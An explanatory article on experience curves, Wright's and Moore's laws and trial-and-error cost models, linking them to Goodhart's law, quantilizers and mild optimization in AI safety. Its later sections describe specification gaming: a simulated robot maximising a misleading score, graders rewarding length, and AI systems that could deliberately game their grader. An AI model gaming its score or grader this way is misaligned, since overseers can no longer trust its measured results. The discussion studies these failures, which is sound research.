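# Experience curves and incremental improvement in semiconductors and other engineered technologies

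## Experience curves, Moore's law and the question of small steps

An experience curve plots the cost of one unit of a product against cumulative production, the total number of units made to date. For many products, the cost falls steeply at first and then more gently, and on logarithmic scales the points lie close to a straight line. Shipyards, machine-tool makers and chip factories have all produced curves of this shape. The declines can be very large. According to Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), the price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330, from about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars.

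People often credit such declines to long runs of small engineering changes rather than to a few inventions. If they are right, the history of manufacturing bears on whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems that contribute only competent, ordinary improvements could together produce dramatic gains, without anyone optimizing hard for anything.

### Wright's airplanes

Theodore P. Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes* in 1936. According to Colasuonno's *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* (1967), he had begun studying how cost varies with quantity in 1922. Wright plotted cost against an airplane's place in the production sequence and found that the curve straightened out on logarithmic paper. After years of collecting data, he had one series of fewer than 150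 airplanes and another of fewer than 40, according to Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*. Wright nonetheless described bends in his total-cost curve at the 100th, 1,000th and 10,000th unit, so part of it extended far beyond his data.

The relationship, now called Wright's law, is

C(n) = C(1) · n⁻ʷ

where C(1) is the cost of the first unit, C(n) is the cost once cumulative production reaches n, and w is a positive constant that differs from product to product. Replace n with 2n and the cost picks up a factor of 2⁻ʷ, whatever n was. The same percentage therefore comes off at every doubling. That percentage, 1 − 2⁻ʷ, is the learning rate.

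If w = 0.322, each doubling of cumulative output multiplies cost by 2⁻ʷ = 0.80, a learning rate of 20%. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) treats this rate as typical of published studies. *Profit from the Learning Curve* (Hirschmann, 1964) gives the example of airplanes: the fourth took 80% as much direct labor as the second, the eighth 80% as much as the fourth, and the hundredth 80% as much as the fiftieth. After ten doublings, cost falls to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11% of its starting level. Ten doublings from the first airplane take 1,024 airplanes, while ten from the thousandth take about a million, because each further 20% reduction requires the factory to build as many new airplanes as it has already built.

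Learning rates vary with the kind of work. Hirschmann associated a 20% rate with airframe work that is three-quarters assembly, about 15% with an even split between assembly and machining, and about 10% with work where machines set the pace for three-quarters of the job. Over ten doublings of cumulative output, a 10% rate reduces cost to 35% of its initial level, compared with 11% for a 20% rate.

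Wright tracked the cumulative average, which is the mean labor cost of all the airplanes built so far. J. R. Crawford, working with aircraft data from the Second World War, later proposed using the hours for each single airplane. US government cost estimators still use Wright's version. In the worked example in *Cumulative Average Formulation*, guidance from the Government Accountability Office, the first 10 units cost $100 each on average, the first 20 cost $90 and the first 40 cost $81. Choosing one measure over the other shifts the level of the curve but hardly affects its slope. If the average over n units is proportional to n⁻ʷ, the total is proportional to n¹⁻ʷ, and the next unit costs about (1 − w) times the average. At a learning rate of 20%, the newest airplane takes roughly 68% of the average labor, and after the first few units both the average and the labor for the newest airplane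 fall by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative output.

Wright attributed the decline to three causes. Workers grow more proficient and are disconcerted by fewer changes, set-up time is spread over more airplanes, and better tooling lets a factory use less skilled labor. Mishina observes that Adam Smith gave nearly the same causes in 1776 for the output of a pin factory, where they followed from the scale of production and the division of labor. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, notes that Wright avoided calling his result a learning curve, and that only one of his three explanations is unambiguously a case of an organization learning. The Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, was less cautious. In *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)*, it dated its version of the curve to 1966 and declared that client work had since proved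 it universal. Thompson reports that by 1968 the firm was asserting that costs fall by 20–30% with every doubling, without limit.

### Moore's two forecasts

Gordon Moore, a chemist who directed research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, asked in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip to minimize the cost of each. Adding components spreads the cost of silicon and packaging over more of them. But larger circuits fail more often, so the yield (the share of chips that work) drops and the cost per component eventually rises again. The cheapest size in 1965 was about 50 components, and Moore estimated that this number had been doubling roughly every year. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew his trend line through five points, from 1959 to 1964. Extending the line to 1975 gave him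 65,000 components on a chip.

Moore wrote that "only the engineering effort" was needed to raise yields as high as economics justified, without fundamental research or replacing existing processes.

In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) attributed the 65,000-fold increase in components per chip since the first planar transistor of 1959 to three causes. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20, or a little over four of the 16 doublings, and finer lines for a factor of about 32, or five doublings. The remaining factor of about 100, or nearly seven doublings, came from what Moore called circuit and device cleverness, chiefly designs that wasted less of the surface on isolation and wiring. Moore thought this last source was nearly used up and expected only one more factor of four from it. He forecast that by the end of the decade the number of components would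 double every two years instead of every year.

The name "Moore's law" came later. Moore credited it to Carver Mead, a professor at the California Institute of Technology, and Mollick (2006) traces its popularity to two articles that Robert Noyce, Moore's partner in founding Intel, wrote for *Science* and *Scientific American* in 1977. After that, its meaning changed. For some years people applied the law mainly to the density of memory chips. Others applied it to processor speed, with a doubling every 18 months, a figure found in neither of Moore's papers. Researchers then noticed that hard drives, whose performance depends on different physics, also improved exponentially, and went on to study products unrelated to computing. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) uses the broad sense now common in studies of technology, in which Moore's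 law holds wherever unit cost falls by a steady percentage per year.

Wright's law relates cost to the total number of units made, while Moore's law, in the broad sense, relates it to time. When production grows exponentially, as it usually has, both formulas fit the same historical data.

### What a thousand small gains come to

Small percentage improvements compound. Seventy successive improvements of 1% double performance, and a thousand multiply it by 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. If each had added 1% of the original performance instead, a thousand would have made the product only 11 times better. With compounding, the 2,330-fold fall in solar module prices equals roughly 780 successive gains of 1%, and Moore's 65,000-fold increase equals about 1,100. Nobody has shown that the real histories consisted of such steps, but an industry with thousands of engineers could plausibly make that many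 over decades.

Costs do not always fall, even in industries with plenty of experience. Over 150 years the inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated within a factor of about three with no downward trend, according to Farmer and Lafond, and the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States has generally risen two- or threefold since the first plants.

Someone has to find the improvements. Hirschmann, an enthusiast for the learning curve, thought that progress continues so long as people are "encouraged, or even ordered" to seek it. He also noted that the labor per airplane jumps back up when a factory changes the model or halts production long enough for workers to forget. The improvements must also be real. A test accurate only to 2% can't reliably detect a 1% gain, so a team that keeps every change that looked better will keep many that did nothing. If half of the thousand changes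 did nothing, the total improvement is a factor of about 145 instead of 21,000.

Changes can also undo one another. A thinner panel saves material but may buckle in the riveting jig and slow the riveters down. If a quarter of the thousand changes each make things worse by as much as a good one makes them better, the total is again about 145. Interaction between parts is central to the model of McNerney and colleagues, which keeps random changes only when they lower the combined cost of all the parts they affect. This is enough to produce a power law like Wright's.

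### Goodhart's law and the case for ordinary steps

The arithmetic does not specify what is improving. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that no single number captures the performance of a technology, since a computer has a speed, storage capacity, size, price and look. They settle for inflation-adjusted unit cost because it allows comparison. Unit cost is a measurable proxy for what people want. Labor hours per airframe do not measure how well the airplane flies or how long it lasts.

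A proxy that works for choosing between two options can fail when used to pick the best of thousands. Suppose a traveler wants a good dinner and has only online star ratings to go on. Choosing the better rated of two restaurants is sensible, because ratings loosely follow quality. But if the traveler sorts all 5,000 restaurants in the city by rating, the perfect score at the top may well rest on six reviews, four of them by the owner's relatives. The ratings are the same in both cases. But a high rating can come from good food or from some error or trick, and the more candidates there are, the more likely it is that one with a misleading rating will rank above every restaurant whose rating reflects its food. If all travelers start choosing this way, owners will also start buying reviews.

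Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking what people want once someone selects for it hard. Optimization strength describes how hard someone selects, and one simple measure of it is the number of options the winner had to beat, which was one in the traveler's first dinner and 4,999 in the second. Researchers often measure it on a logarithmic scale, in bits, and have proposed rules called quantilizers that limit it by choosing at random among the better ordinary options. People who work on AI safety worry about choices like the second dinner, because a powerful system that searches an enormous range of plans for the highest score may find one that scores very well and does something terrible. This is why they are interested in mild optimization, which means getting good results without pushing any measure to its extreme.

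Experience curves seem to offer encouragement here, and the reasoning fits into four steps:

1. Hard selection on a proxy is what makes the proxy fail. Under mild selection it remains a fair guide.
2. Great technologies came from steps that were each ordinary, a few percent or less, which competent engineers picked from a modest number of alternatives.
3. AI systems could supply steps of this kind, and in large numbers.
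4. So great gains may need no strong optimization.

Researchers can test directly whether AI systems can supply such steps. The argument is more open to challenge in its account of history and in its inference from single steps to their combined effect.

Progress described as a series of small steps may not have happened that way. An experience curve records totals, so a thousand tiny changes could produce the same smooth line as thirty substantial ones that happened to arrive at regular intervals. Mollick lists versions of Intel's 486 processor that ran 20 million instructions per second in 1989, 27 million in 1990 and 41 million in 1991, all with the same number of transistors. Those are increases of 35% and about 50%. Each release may have combined many minor refinements or relied on one or two good ideas, and the speed figures are not enough to tell which. The history of Moore's law is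 also less regular than it looks. Moore's graph has no chips from 1965 to 1968, because he plotted only those that came near the limit of what manufacturers could make, and Mollick argues that "Moore's law" is really several different laws that replaced one another as the industry changed.

It is also uncertain whether experience caused the improvement. Cumulative production and the rate of production usually rise together, so Mishina doubts that cost figures alone can separate learning from economies of scale, and Thompson concludes that there is insufficient direct evidence for the organizational-learning interpretation. Mollick describes how chip firms built their production schedules around the expected trend, which made it a self-fulfilling prophecy. If an industry sets a target years ahead and discards whatever misses it, it may be selecting much more strongly than the phrase "ordinary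 engineering" suggests.

The other weak point would remain even if every step had been as small as assumed, because many small steps may add up to strong optimization. If the traveler searches the city again but compares only two restaurants at a time, always keeping the better rated and comparing it with the next, each choice is as mild as possible, yet after 4,999 of them the traveler ends up in the cousins' restaurant.

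An aircraft factory is in a somewhat different position because its customers fly one batch before they order the next. They can stop ordering an airplane that is cheap to build but prone to cracking, although the labor figures don't include the cracking. This check catches only faults that show up before the factory has introduced its next few hundred changes.

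## Models in which trial and error produces steady cost declines

In several mathematical models, a factory's costs follow Wright's law even when the factory tries changes at random, as long as it tests each one and keeps only those that lower the cost. The models also let researchers count the failed changes behind a smooth curve and see how much each successful one lowered the cost, which cost records seldom allow.

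### Muth's random search

Muth's *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (1986) models a factory's progress as a random search within a fixed population of possible methods. From time to time, the factory picks a method at random, measures its cost, and adopts it if it is cheaper than the current one. In the simplest case, the cost starts at 1, and a random method is equally likely to cost any amount between 0 and 1.

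The chance that the next method beats the current cost c is then c itself. At a cost of 0.2, for example, one proposal in five is an improvement. There is also a second way to work out this chance. After t attempts, the next proposal succeeds only if it is the cheapest of all t + 1, and each of them is equally likely to be the cheapest. The chance, averaged over many factories, is therefore 1/(t + 1), and the average cost must be the same number:

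c(t) = 1/(1 + t)

The average cost is 0.1 after 9 attempts and 0.001 after 999. After the first few, each doubling of the number of attempts roughly halves the average cost, a learning rate of 50%.

Very few of the attempts succeed. The first always does, because the factory starts from the worst possible cost, but the second succeeds with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/3, and so on. The expected number of accepted changes in 1,000 attempts is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/1,000, or about 7.5. Roughly three of these come in the first ten attempts and about 2.3 in the last nine hundred, and another thousand attempts would add about 0.7.

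In trial and error, each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Erdil and Sevilla (2023) explain why in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*. If 10% of possible methods are better than the current one, finding a better one takes about ten tries. On average, only 5% of methods will be better than the replacement, so the next improvement takes about twenty. They also prove that, in the long run, each new record takes about 2.7 times as many attempts to reach as the one before.

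These few steps are large. An accepted method can cost anything between zero and the old cost, and on average it cuts the cost in half. Occasional cuts of 90% account for much of the total decline. The formula gives a smooth line because it averages over many factories. At any one factory, costs would stay flat for long periods and drop suddenly a few times.

The steps become small when the product has many parts. Suppose a product has 100 brackets, each made by its own method, and changing one method doesn't affect the others. After 100,000 attempts, about 1,000 for each bracket, the total cost has again fallen about a thousandfold. This time the factory has adopted about 750 changes, and a typical one cut the total cost at the time by a little under 1%. But the factory has also rejected more than 99,000 proposals, and towards the end it adopts only about one in a thousand. A change whose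 effect on the product is small enough to look like ordinary engineering can therefore be the only one adopted out of a thousand proposals.

Muth pointed out that random search also explains why, in real cost records, improvement can start more slowly than the later power law would imply, comes irregularly, and eventually stops.

### Parts that have to change together

Changing one part of a technology usually affects other parts. Auerswald, Kauffman and colleagues (2000), in *The production recipes approach to modeling technological innovation*, built this into a model of learning on the shop floor. They described a technology by its recipe, the complete account of the engineering process, in which a change to one step can alter the cost of others. Their simulations matched observed experience curves for suitable parameter values.

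A simulation with several adjustable parameters can match a curve without explaining it. McNerney and colleagues therefore simplified the recipe model, for instance by giving each part an unlimited supply of alternative methods, until they could derive the curve mathematically. Their product consists of n parts, which may also be steps in a process, such as moving a box across a room by forklift or by conveyor belt. The total cost is the sum of the costs of the parts, and each part affects d parts, counting itself. Every attempt at innovation then goes as follows:

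1. Pick a part at random.
2. Find its cluster, meaning the part itself and the d − 1 others whose costs depend on it.
3. Draw a new random cost for every part in the cluster.
4. If the new costs add up to less than the old ones, adopt them all. Otherwise keep all the old ones.

A single part may become more expensive under this rule, provided that the rest of its cluster makes up for it.

Success is rarer in larger clusters because the new costs of all the parts must be low at once. With one part and evenly spread costs, halving the current cost halves the chance that a random proposal beats it. With two parts, each proposal can be plotted as a point in a square, with one part's new cost on each axis. The proposals that beat the current cost form a small triangle in one corner, and halving the current cost leaves a quarter of the triangle's area. With three parts, they fill the corner of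 a cube, and halving the cost leaves an eighth of the volume. In general, the chance of success is proportional to the cluster's current cost raised to the power d, the number of parts.

Good methods may also be scarcer than an even spread implies. The model expresses this with a number γ (gamma), defined so that the chance of a random method costing less than c is proportional to c^γ when c is small. With γ = 1 costs are evenly spread near zero, and with γ = 2 a method at half the cost is four times as hard to find. Putting the two effects together, the chance of success is proportional to c^(γd). A successful change removes, on average, a constant fraction of the current cost, so the expected saving per attempt contains one more factor of c:

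dc/dt = −K · c^(γd + 1)

where K is a constant. After many attempts the solution approaches

c ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

This is Wright's law, with attempts in place of units produced and with w = 1/(γd).

Clusters in real designs vary in size, so McNerney and colleagues replace d with the design complexity d\*. A part can become cheaper through changes to its own cluster or to the cluster of any other part that affects it, and the smallest of these clusters is the easiest route. To calculate d\*, they find the size of that smallest cluster for each part and take the largest of these sizes. The result is the number of parts that must change together to improve the part that is hardest to improve. The exponent is then 1/(γd\*).

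If γd\* = 3, the exponent is 1/3. Each doubling of attempts then multiplies the cost by 2^(−1/3), or about 0.79. This is a learning rate of about 21%, close to the figure many studies report. Halving the cost makes a successful proposal 2³ = 8 times rarer, so each halving takes eight times as many total attempts. A factory that reached some cost after 1,000 attempts would need about 8,000 attempts in total to halve it and 64,000 to halve it again.

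The exponent does not depend on the number of parts. More parts only prolong the slow start, so a complicated machine can in the long run improve at the same rate as a simple one if its parts are equally independent. With γ = 1, reducing d\* from 3 to 2 would raise the learning rate from 21% to 29%. Koen Frenken, an economist of innovation at Eindhoven University of Technology, told MIT News that firms should therefore spend research money on simplifying existing technologies as well as on inventing new ones.

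In the extreme case, every part depends on every other, so each attempt must redesign the whole product. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) compares this kind of blind search with one that keeps partial successes. If a sequence has L places with b options at each, finding the one right sequence by drawing whole sequences at random takes on the order of b^L draws, or ten billion for ten places and ten options. If the searcher can settle one place at a time and keep it, about a hundred draws are enough. Testing and keeping part of a design therefore helps far more than a moderately better supply of ideas.

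### Why some technologies improve in jumps

Individual cost histories in the model can differ a great deal from the average. McNerney and colleagues simulated three designs of seven parts each, 50,000 times per design. In one design, four parts tied for the slowest to improve, each through a cluster of two. These four came to account for most of the cost, but they improved at different times, so their sudden drops in cost averaged out and the total fell fairly steadily.

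In another design, one part could improve only when four parts changed together, while every other part needed at most two to change. The other parts became cheap, so the difficult one came to account for nearly all of the total cost. Random proposals for its cluster of four hardly ever succeeded, so the product's cost stayed level for long periods and dropped sharply when one did.

Tight links between parts on their own only slow progress, which becomes erratic when only a few parts hold back the rest. A product with hundreds of equally linked parts would improve slowly but smoothly. Many parts improving side by side should therefore produce a smooth experience curve, even if each part improves in jumps.

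### How the models compare with real records

The formula is hard to test on real technologies because nobody counts failed attempts. Researchers usually substitute cumulative production, which works only if a factory makes about the same number of attempts for every unit it builds. McNerney and colleagues also concede that γ is hard to measure separately. An exponent of 1/3 could come from γ = 1 with clusters of three, or from γ = 3 with parts that don't interact. The model can therefore fit almost any measured learning rate after the fact. Its prediction that technologies improve more slowly when their parts interact more would be easier to refute.

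Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested this on 27 technologies whose performance improved by 3% to 65% a year. Detailed maps of how parts interact hardly exist for such a range of products, so they used patents instead. They took about 100 of the most cited patents for each technology and counted six words or word roots that tend to indicate problems between parts, including "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome". Aircraft and electric power transmission had the highest counts, and CT scanners and superconductors had some of the lowest. The rate of improvement rose with the inverse of the count, as predicted, but the correlation was 0.56, which leaves more than two thirds of the variation between technologies unexplained.

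Word count is a crude measure of design complexity. The authors did not expect a perfect fit anyway, because *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) had already identified a second cause of the differences, which is how strongly performance responds to changes in a design variable such as size. But the result held up when the authors repeated the calculation on 20 random selections of 14 technologies, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.81.

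Basnet and Magee also give a physical reason to expect the pattern, drawn from the engineer Daniel Whitney. Chips process information at very low power, and their designers can deliberately mismatch the electrical properties of neighboring circuits so that one hardly disturbs the other. But machines that transmit power work efficiently only when connected parts match. High power also produces heat and other side effects, and limits on weight force a single component to do several jobs.

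The assumption of blind draws from a fixed population fits the evidence less well. Erdil and Sevilla examined records in speedrunning, where players compete to finish a video game as fast as possible, and on machine-learning benchmarks. Under that assumption, if people made attempts at a constant rate, the time between records should have grown by a factor of about 2.7 with each new record. In both sets of data it stayed roughly constant or grew slowly.

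Random search can produce steady improvement if the number of attempts grows fast enough. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) treats new ideas as combinations of old ones. Ten ingredients allow about a thousand combinations and twenty allow about a million, so a steadily growing stock of ingredients can offset the growing difficulty of finding something better. Erdil and Sevilla argued that the model explains very little if the modeler can choose both the rate of attempts and the distribution of their quality, because it can then fit any series of records.

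The latest extension instead changes how new solutions are generated. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) uses data on 6.8 million solutions to 6,700 tasks, ranging from superconducting materials and protein structures to data-science contests and Formula 1 racing. In all nine fields, the number of records grew faster than it would have with blind draws, but more slowly than the number of attempts. Records also came in bursts, and the longer a field had gone without one, the longer the next was likely to take.

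In Yin and Wang's model, people occasionally redraw every component of a solution. Otherwise they redraw one component of the best solution so far until it improves, then move on to the next. The number of records then grows roughly as n/ln n, where n is the number of attempts. For 1,000 attempts this is about 145, compared with 7.5 for Muth's single part. Records stay this frequent because the model assumes an unlimited number of components, so there is always one that nobody has refined yet. With a fixed number, records would eventually become rare again. Yin and Wang also count records but don't measure how much each one improved on the last, so their data can't confirm that costs follow a power law.

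A series of programming contests tested one consequence of building on the best solution. The organizers at first showed all entries to everyone, but in later contests they hid them for the first two days. Contestants set about 2.3 times as many records when they could see one another's work as they did in an equal period when they could not. When entries were visible, contestants could improve the leading program piece by piece, much as the factory in the model improves its current product.

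### What does the selecting

In the model by McNerney and colleagues, the factory proposes changes without drawing on earlier attempts or any knowledge of the technology. All the progress comes from step 4, where the factory compares costs and discards whatever is worse. The final design has therefore beaten many others. Blind proposals and a reliable test are enough to produce Wright's law.

Skill still helps in this model. Suppose an engineer's proposals, or those of an AI system, are always ten times as likely to succeed as random ones. Progress at any given cost is then ten times as fast, which has the same effect as making ten times as many attempts. With γd\* = 3, the cost after a given large number of attempts is a little less than half what it would have been with random proposals. The learning rate remains 21% unless the proposals keep getting better relative to random ones as the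 cost falls. A thoughtful designer might manage this, and McNerney and colleagues suggest letting proposals build on the current design to make the model more realistic.

The reliability of the test matters more as good proposals become rarer. In Muth's model, only about one proposal in a thousand is an improvement after 1,000 attempts. If the test wrongly passed one in every hundred of the more expensive methods, the factory would by then be adopting ten bad changes for every good one. The average cost would stop falling at about 3.7% of its starting level, whereas a perfect test would have brought it to 0.1% after 1,000 attempts and lower after that.

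Costs in McNerney and colleagues' model can also keep falling towards zero. A real bracket contains steel, so it can't cost less than the steel unless someone finds another material. Evenson and Kislev's *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (1976) offers one account of how such limits move. It describes applied research as a search within a given distribution of possibilities, and basic research as what shifts that distribution. In their model, the long-run pace of improvement depends on basic knowledge, and more applied research only narrows the gap between what the factory does and what is currently possible.

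The model also records only cost, so a weak bracket passes the test as easily as a strong one at the same price. Similarly, labor figures don't reflect the cracking in a cheap airplane.

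## How much optimization a chain of mild choices adds up to

When a factory improves a product a thousand times, choosing among a few options each time, each choice rules out only a few alternatives. The finished product can still be one that nobody would ever have found by luck. Researchers can measure the optimization in a single choice and in the finished product on the same scale, and the finished product has far more of it.

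### Bits of selection

Choosing the better of two options is one bit of selection, and each additional bit doubles the number of options. Choosing the best of N options is therefore log₂ N bits, or about 3.3 for the best of ten and 10 for the best of 1,000. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, extends the idea to outcomes that nobody picked from a list. He ranks all possible outcomes by preference and calculates the fraction that are at least as good as the one achieved. If that fraction is one in a million, the outcome represents about 20 bits.

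Suppose a product has 1,000 parts, each available in ten versions, and the cost of one part doesn't depend on the others. Engineers can find the cheapest design with 10,000 tests by trying every version of every part. Someone who picked a version of each part at random would have a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of matching that design. Each choice is worth 3.3 bits, and bits add across parts, so the whole design represents about 3,300 bits, compared with about 270 to single out one atom in the observable universe.

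### Why so rare a design costs so little to find

Because the parts are independent, the engineers can test each one separately, so the number of tests adds up across parts instead of multiplying. The cheapest hinge is the cheapest whichever panel sits next to it, so once the engineers have chosen it, they never have to test hinges again.

A searcher who settles a sequence one place at a time gains the same advantage over one who draws whole sequences. Herbert Simon's example, described in the University of Colorado lecture notes *Chapter 8*, is a defective safe whose dials click at their correct settings, so each can be set separately. A factory can search this way when it can measure the effect of one change by itself. If it knows only the cost of the finished product, and the parts affect one another, it has to try combinations.

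Partial results must also survive until the rest is done. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who make equally complicated watches of 1,000 parts. Each time they add a part, there is a 1% chance that a phone call interrupts them. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and so on, so he loses only a few minutes' work to each call. Simon estimated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long per watch, but this leaves out some of the time Hora spends on successful subassemblies. Including that time lowers the ratio to about 2,000.

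Simon used the parable to correct an argument about evolution. In 1955, H. Jacobson had estimated how long complex organisms would take to arise, assuming that the time grows in proportion to their improbability. His estimates were so long that evolution looked unlikely to have happened. Simon's calculation, which allows for stable intermediate forms, gives far shorter times.

A manufacturer can put the best hinge and the best panel in the same airplane, but an employer can't combine one applicant's mathematics with another's prose. According to *Selection has a quality ceiling* (2021), an employer who wants k unrelated skills, each of which half the population has, must examine about 2ᵏ people to find one who has them all. Testing everyone alive would supply only about 33 bits of selection.

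Bits in Yudkowsky's sense therefore measure how rare a result is, regardless of the effort spent finding it. One reader of the post objected that a measure of optimization should include the number of trials. Neither bits nor the number of trials quite captures the risk of a bad outcome, which depends on how strongly each choice favored the score and whether the faults it let through can combine.

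### The quantilizer and its guarantee

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer to limit how strongly a system optimizes its score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the rule. It needs a distribution of ordinary actions, such as everything a person might do in the situation, weighted by how likely the person is to do it. A q-quantilizer ranks these actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q, or the best tenth if q = 0.1.

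Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the property that makes this useful. If D(a) is the probability of action a under ordinary behavior and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

for every action. Actions below the cut-off get probability zero, and those above it share the whole probability in their old proportions, so each becomes 1/q times as likely as before. Now let h(a) be the harm an action does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

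expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of ordinary behavior

If ordinary behavior leads to disaster once in a million cases, a 0.1-quantilizer does so at most once in 100,000. This limit holds even for disasters nobody has thought of.

The same bound covers an engineer who takes the best of ten ordinary ideas. An idea can be chosen only if it is among the ten, and the chance of that is at most ten times its chance of turning up in a single try. The expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of an engineer who uses the first idea that comes to mind.

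Taylor also proved that no other rule reaches a higher expected score while offering the same protection. But the protection is relative to ordinary behavior, so it helps little if that behavior is already dangerous. Carey adds the condition that the score errs mainly by overstating how good an action is. Carey shows that when the score instead misses good qualities, either imitating people or maximizing the score gives a better guarantee.

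Carey tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, and the program trained to maximize its points leaned until it fell over. In all three, the maximizers scored well but did the real task badly. The quantilizers always did the real task better than the maximizers, but one clearly beat plain imitation of human play only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01. In the other two, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

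### What happens to the guarantee over n steps

Suppose a factory takes n steps and at each one uses a 0.1-quantilizer or the best of ten ordinary ideas. The guarantee for the whole chain depends on how the harm arises.

Sometimes each step does its own harm, whatever the other steps are. A cheaper paint peels a little sooner, and a cheaper seat cover wears through. If ordinary choices would do harm Hᵢ at step i, selection raises this to at most Hᵢ/q. Adding up the steps gives

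expected total harm ≤ (H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₙ)/q

The chain may have a thousand steps or a million, and its total harm still stays within ten times the ordinary total.

Harm can also depend on the combination. In that case the probability of the whole sequence of choices matters, and it is the product of the probabilities at each step:

Q(a₁) × … × Q(aₙ) ≤ D(a₁) × … × D(aₙ) / qⁿ

After n steps, a particular sequence can thus be (1/q)ⁿ times as likely as under ordinary behavior, and the bound on expected harm grows by the same factor. For q = 0.1 and 20 steps, the factor is 10²⁰. If the ordinary risk of disaster is one in a million, the bound reaches certainty after six steps and is uninformative from then on. MIRI mentions that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, which are also sequences of choices.

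Most real harm probably lies between the two cases. If a fault needs a particular pair of changes, such as a thinner panel and a faster riveting machine, only those two steps matter and the factor is 100, however long the chain. If it needs three changes, the factor is 1,000. In general, harm that involves at most k choices at a time is at most (1/q)ᵏ times its ordinary level. A factory whose changes interact only in small groups therefore has a much lower limit on harm than one where every change affects every other. It will also improve faster, because design complexity slows progress.

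The factor of 10²⁰ is an upper bound, not a forecast. Suppose an airframe cracks if ten or more of its latest 20 changes each removed a little strength, and one ordinary change in ten does so. With ordinary choices, the chance of cracking is about 7 in a million. A 0.1-quantilizer, which picks at random from the cheapest tenth of changes, leaves this chance the same if those changes weaken the airframe no more often than the rest. But if the cheapest tenth are exactly the changes that remove strength, because they save money on metal, every choice weakens the airframe and it is certain to crack. The rule is equally mild in both cases, and the outcome depends on whether the changes that save money are also the ones that remove strength.

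A factory could restore the original guarantee by selecting only once, among complete designs. If engineers drew up ten complete designs from ordinary choices and kept the cheapest, expected harm of every kind would be at most ten times the ordinary level. But the factory would lose most of the progress. With 1,000 independent parts whose costs are normally distributed with similar spreads, choosing the best of ten complete designs saves only about 3% as much as choosing the best of ten for each part. Random differences between the parts largely cancel out in the total, so the ten designs hardly differ in cost.

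### Which failures of the proxy build up

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four kinds of failure under Goodhart's law, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both adopt their list. A chain of small choices affects each kind differently.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is an imperfect guide, and the options that score best tend to be those that were also lucky. Suppose a test's errors and the real differences between options are normally distributed with the same spread. On average, half of any measured gain is real. If a thousand changes appear to save $1,000, they probably save about $500. The overstatement grows as gains accumulate, but it remains the same share of the total, so a factory that knows how unreliable its test is can discount the result. *Embedded Agency* considers this the easiest of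 the four types to beat.

Errors in a score are more dangerous when extreme ones are common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes a score that equals true quality plus an error. With normally distributed errors, Goodhart's law is very weak. When extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality, a higher score can mean lower quality among the top-scoring options. Splitting a search into mild choices helps here. If one option in 1,000 gets a test result far above its true quality, picking the single best scorer out of 10,000 will almost certainly select one of these. If the same 10,000 options are tested in groups of ten, about ten of them will have such results, and each will win its group. About 1% of the chosen parts are then bad, which is a nuisance in seat covers but possibly fatal in wing bolts.

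Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a design outside the range in which the proxy was a good guide. *Embedded Agency* notes that behavior may change sharply at that point, which makes the failure hard to anticipate. Of the four failures, small steps protect least against this one, because it is the most likely to grow with the length of the chain while staying invisible in each step. A quantilizer avoids extremes by keeping to typical actions, but what is typical changes as the design changes. Making a panel 1% thinner is not unusual, but after 70 such steps the panel is about half as thick as it was when engineers learned that thinner panels were safe. Each change was typical for the panel before it, yet the last panel is unlike anything in the original experience.

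Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but neither causes the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a program that grades written answers. Informative answers tend to be long, so the program may learn to reward length, and selecting for high grades then yields longer answers that are no better. The paper predicts that this will look much like regressional Goodhart, since part of each measured gain is not a real improvement. In a chain of choices, part of the gain is false at every step, because longer answers keep earning higher grades. Answers that get 1% longer each round also double in length after about 70 rounds, and readers who did not mind slightly longer answers may not finish ones that long.

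Adversarial Goodhart involves someone who games the proxy on purpose, such as a restaurant owner who buys reviews. A long chain of choices gives that person time to learn. If a supplier discovers at step 10 that the inspectors never open the third crate, it can use that knowledge at every later step, so losses can grow faster than the number of choices. The same could happen with an AI system that trains on the results of earlier rounds. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this failure out because the models it studied in 2022 were not capable enough to game their grader deliberately, and it warned that its findings might not hold once models could.

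### Is the total still mild?

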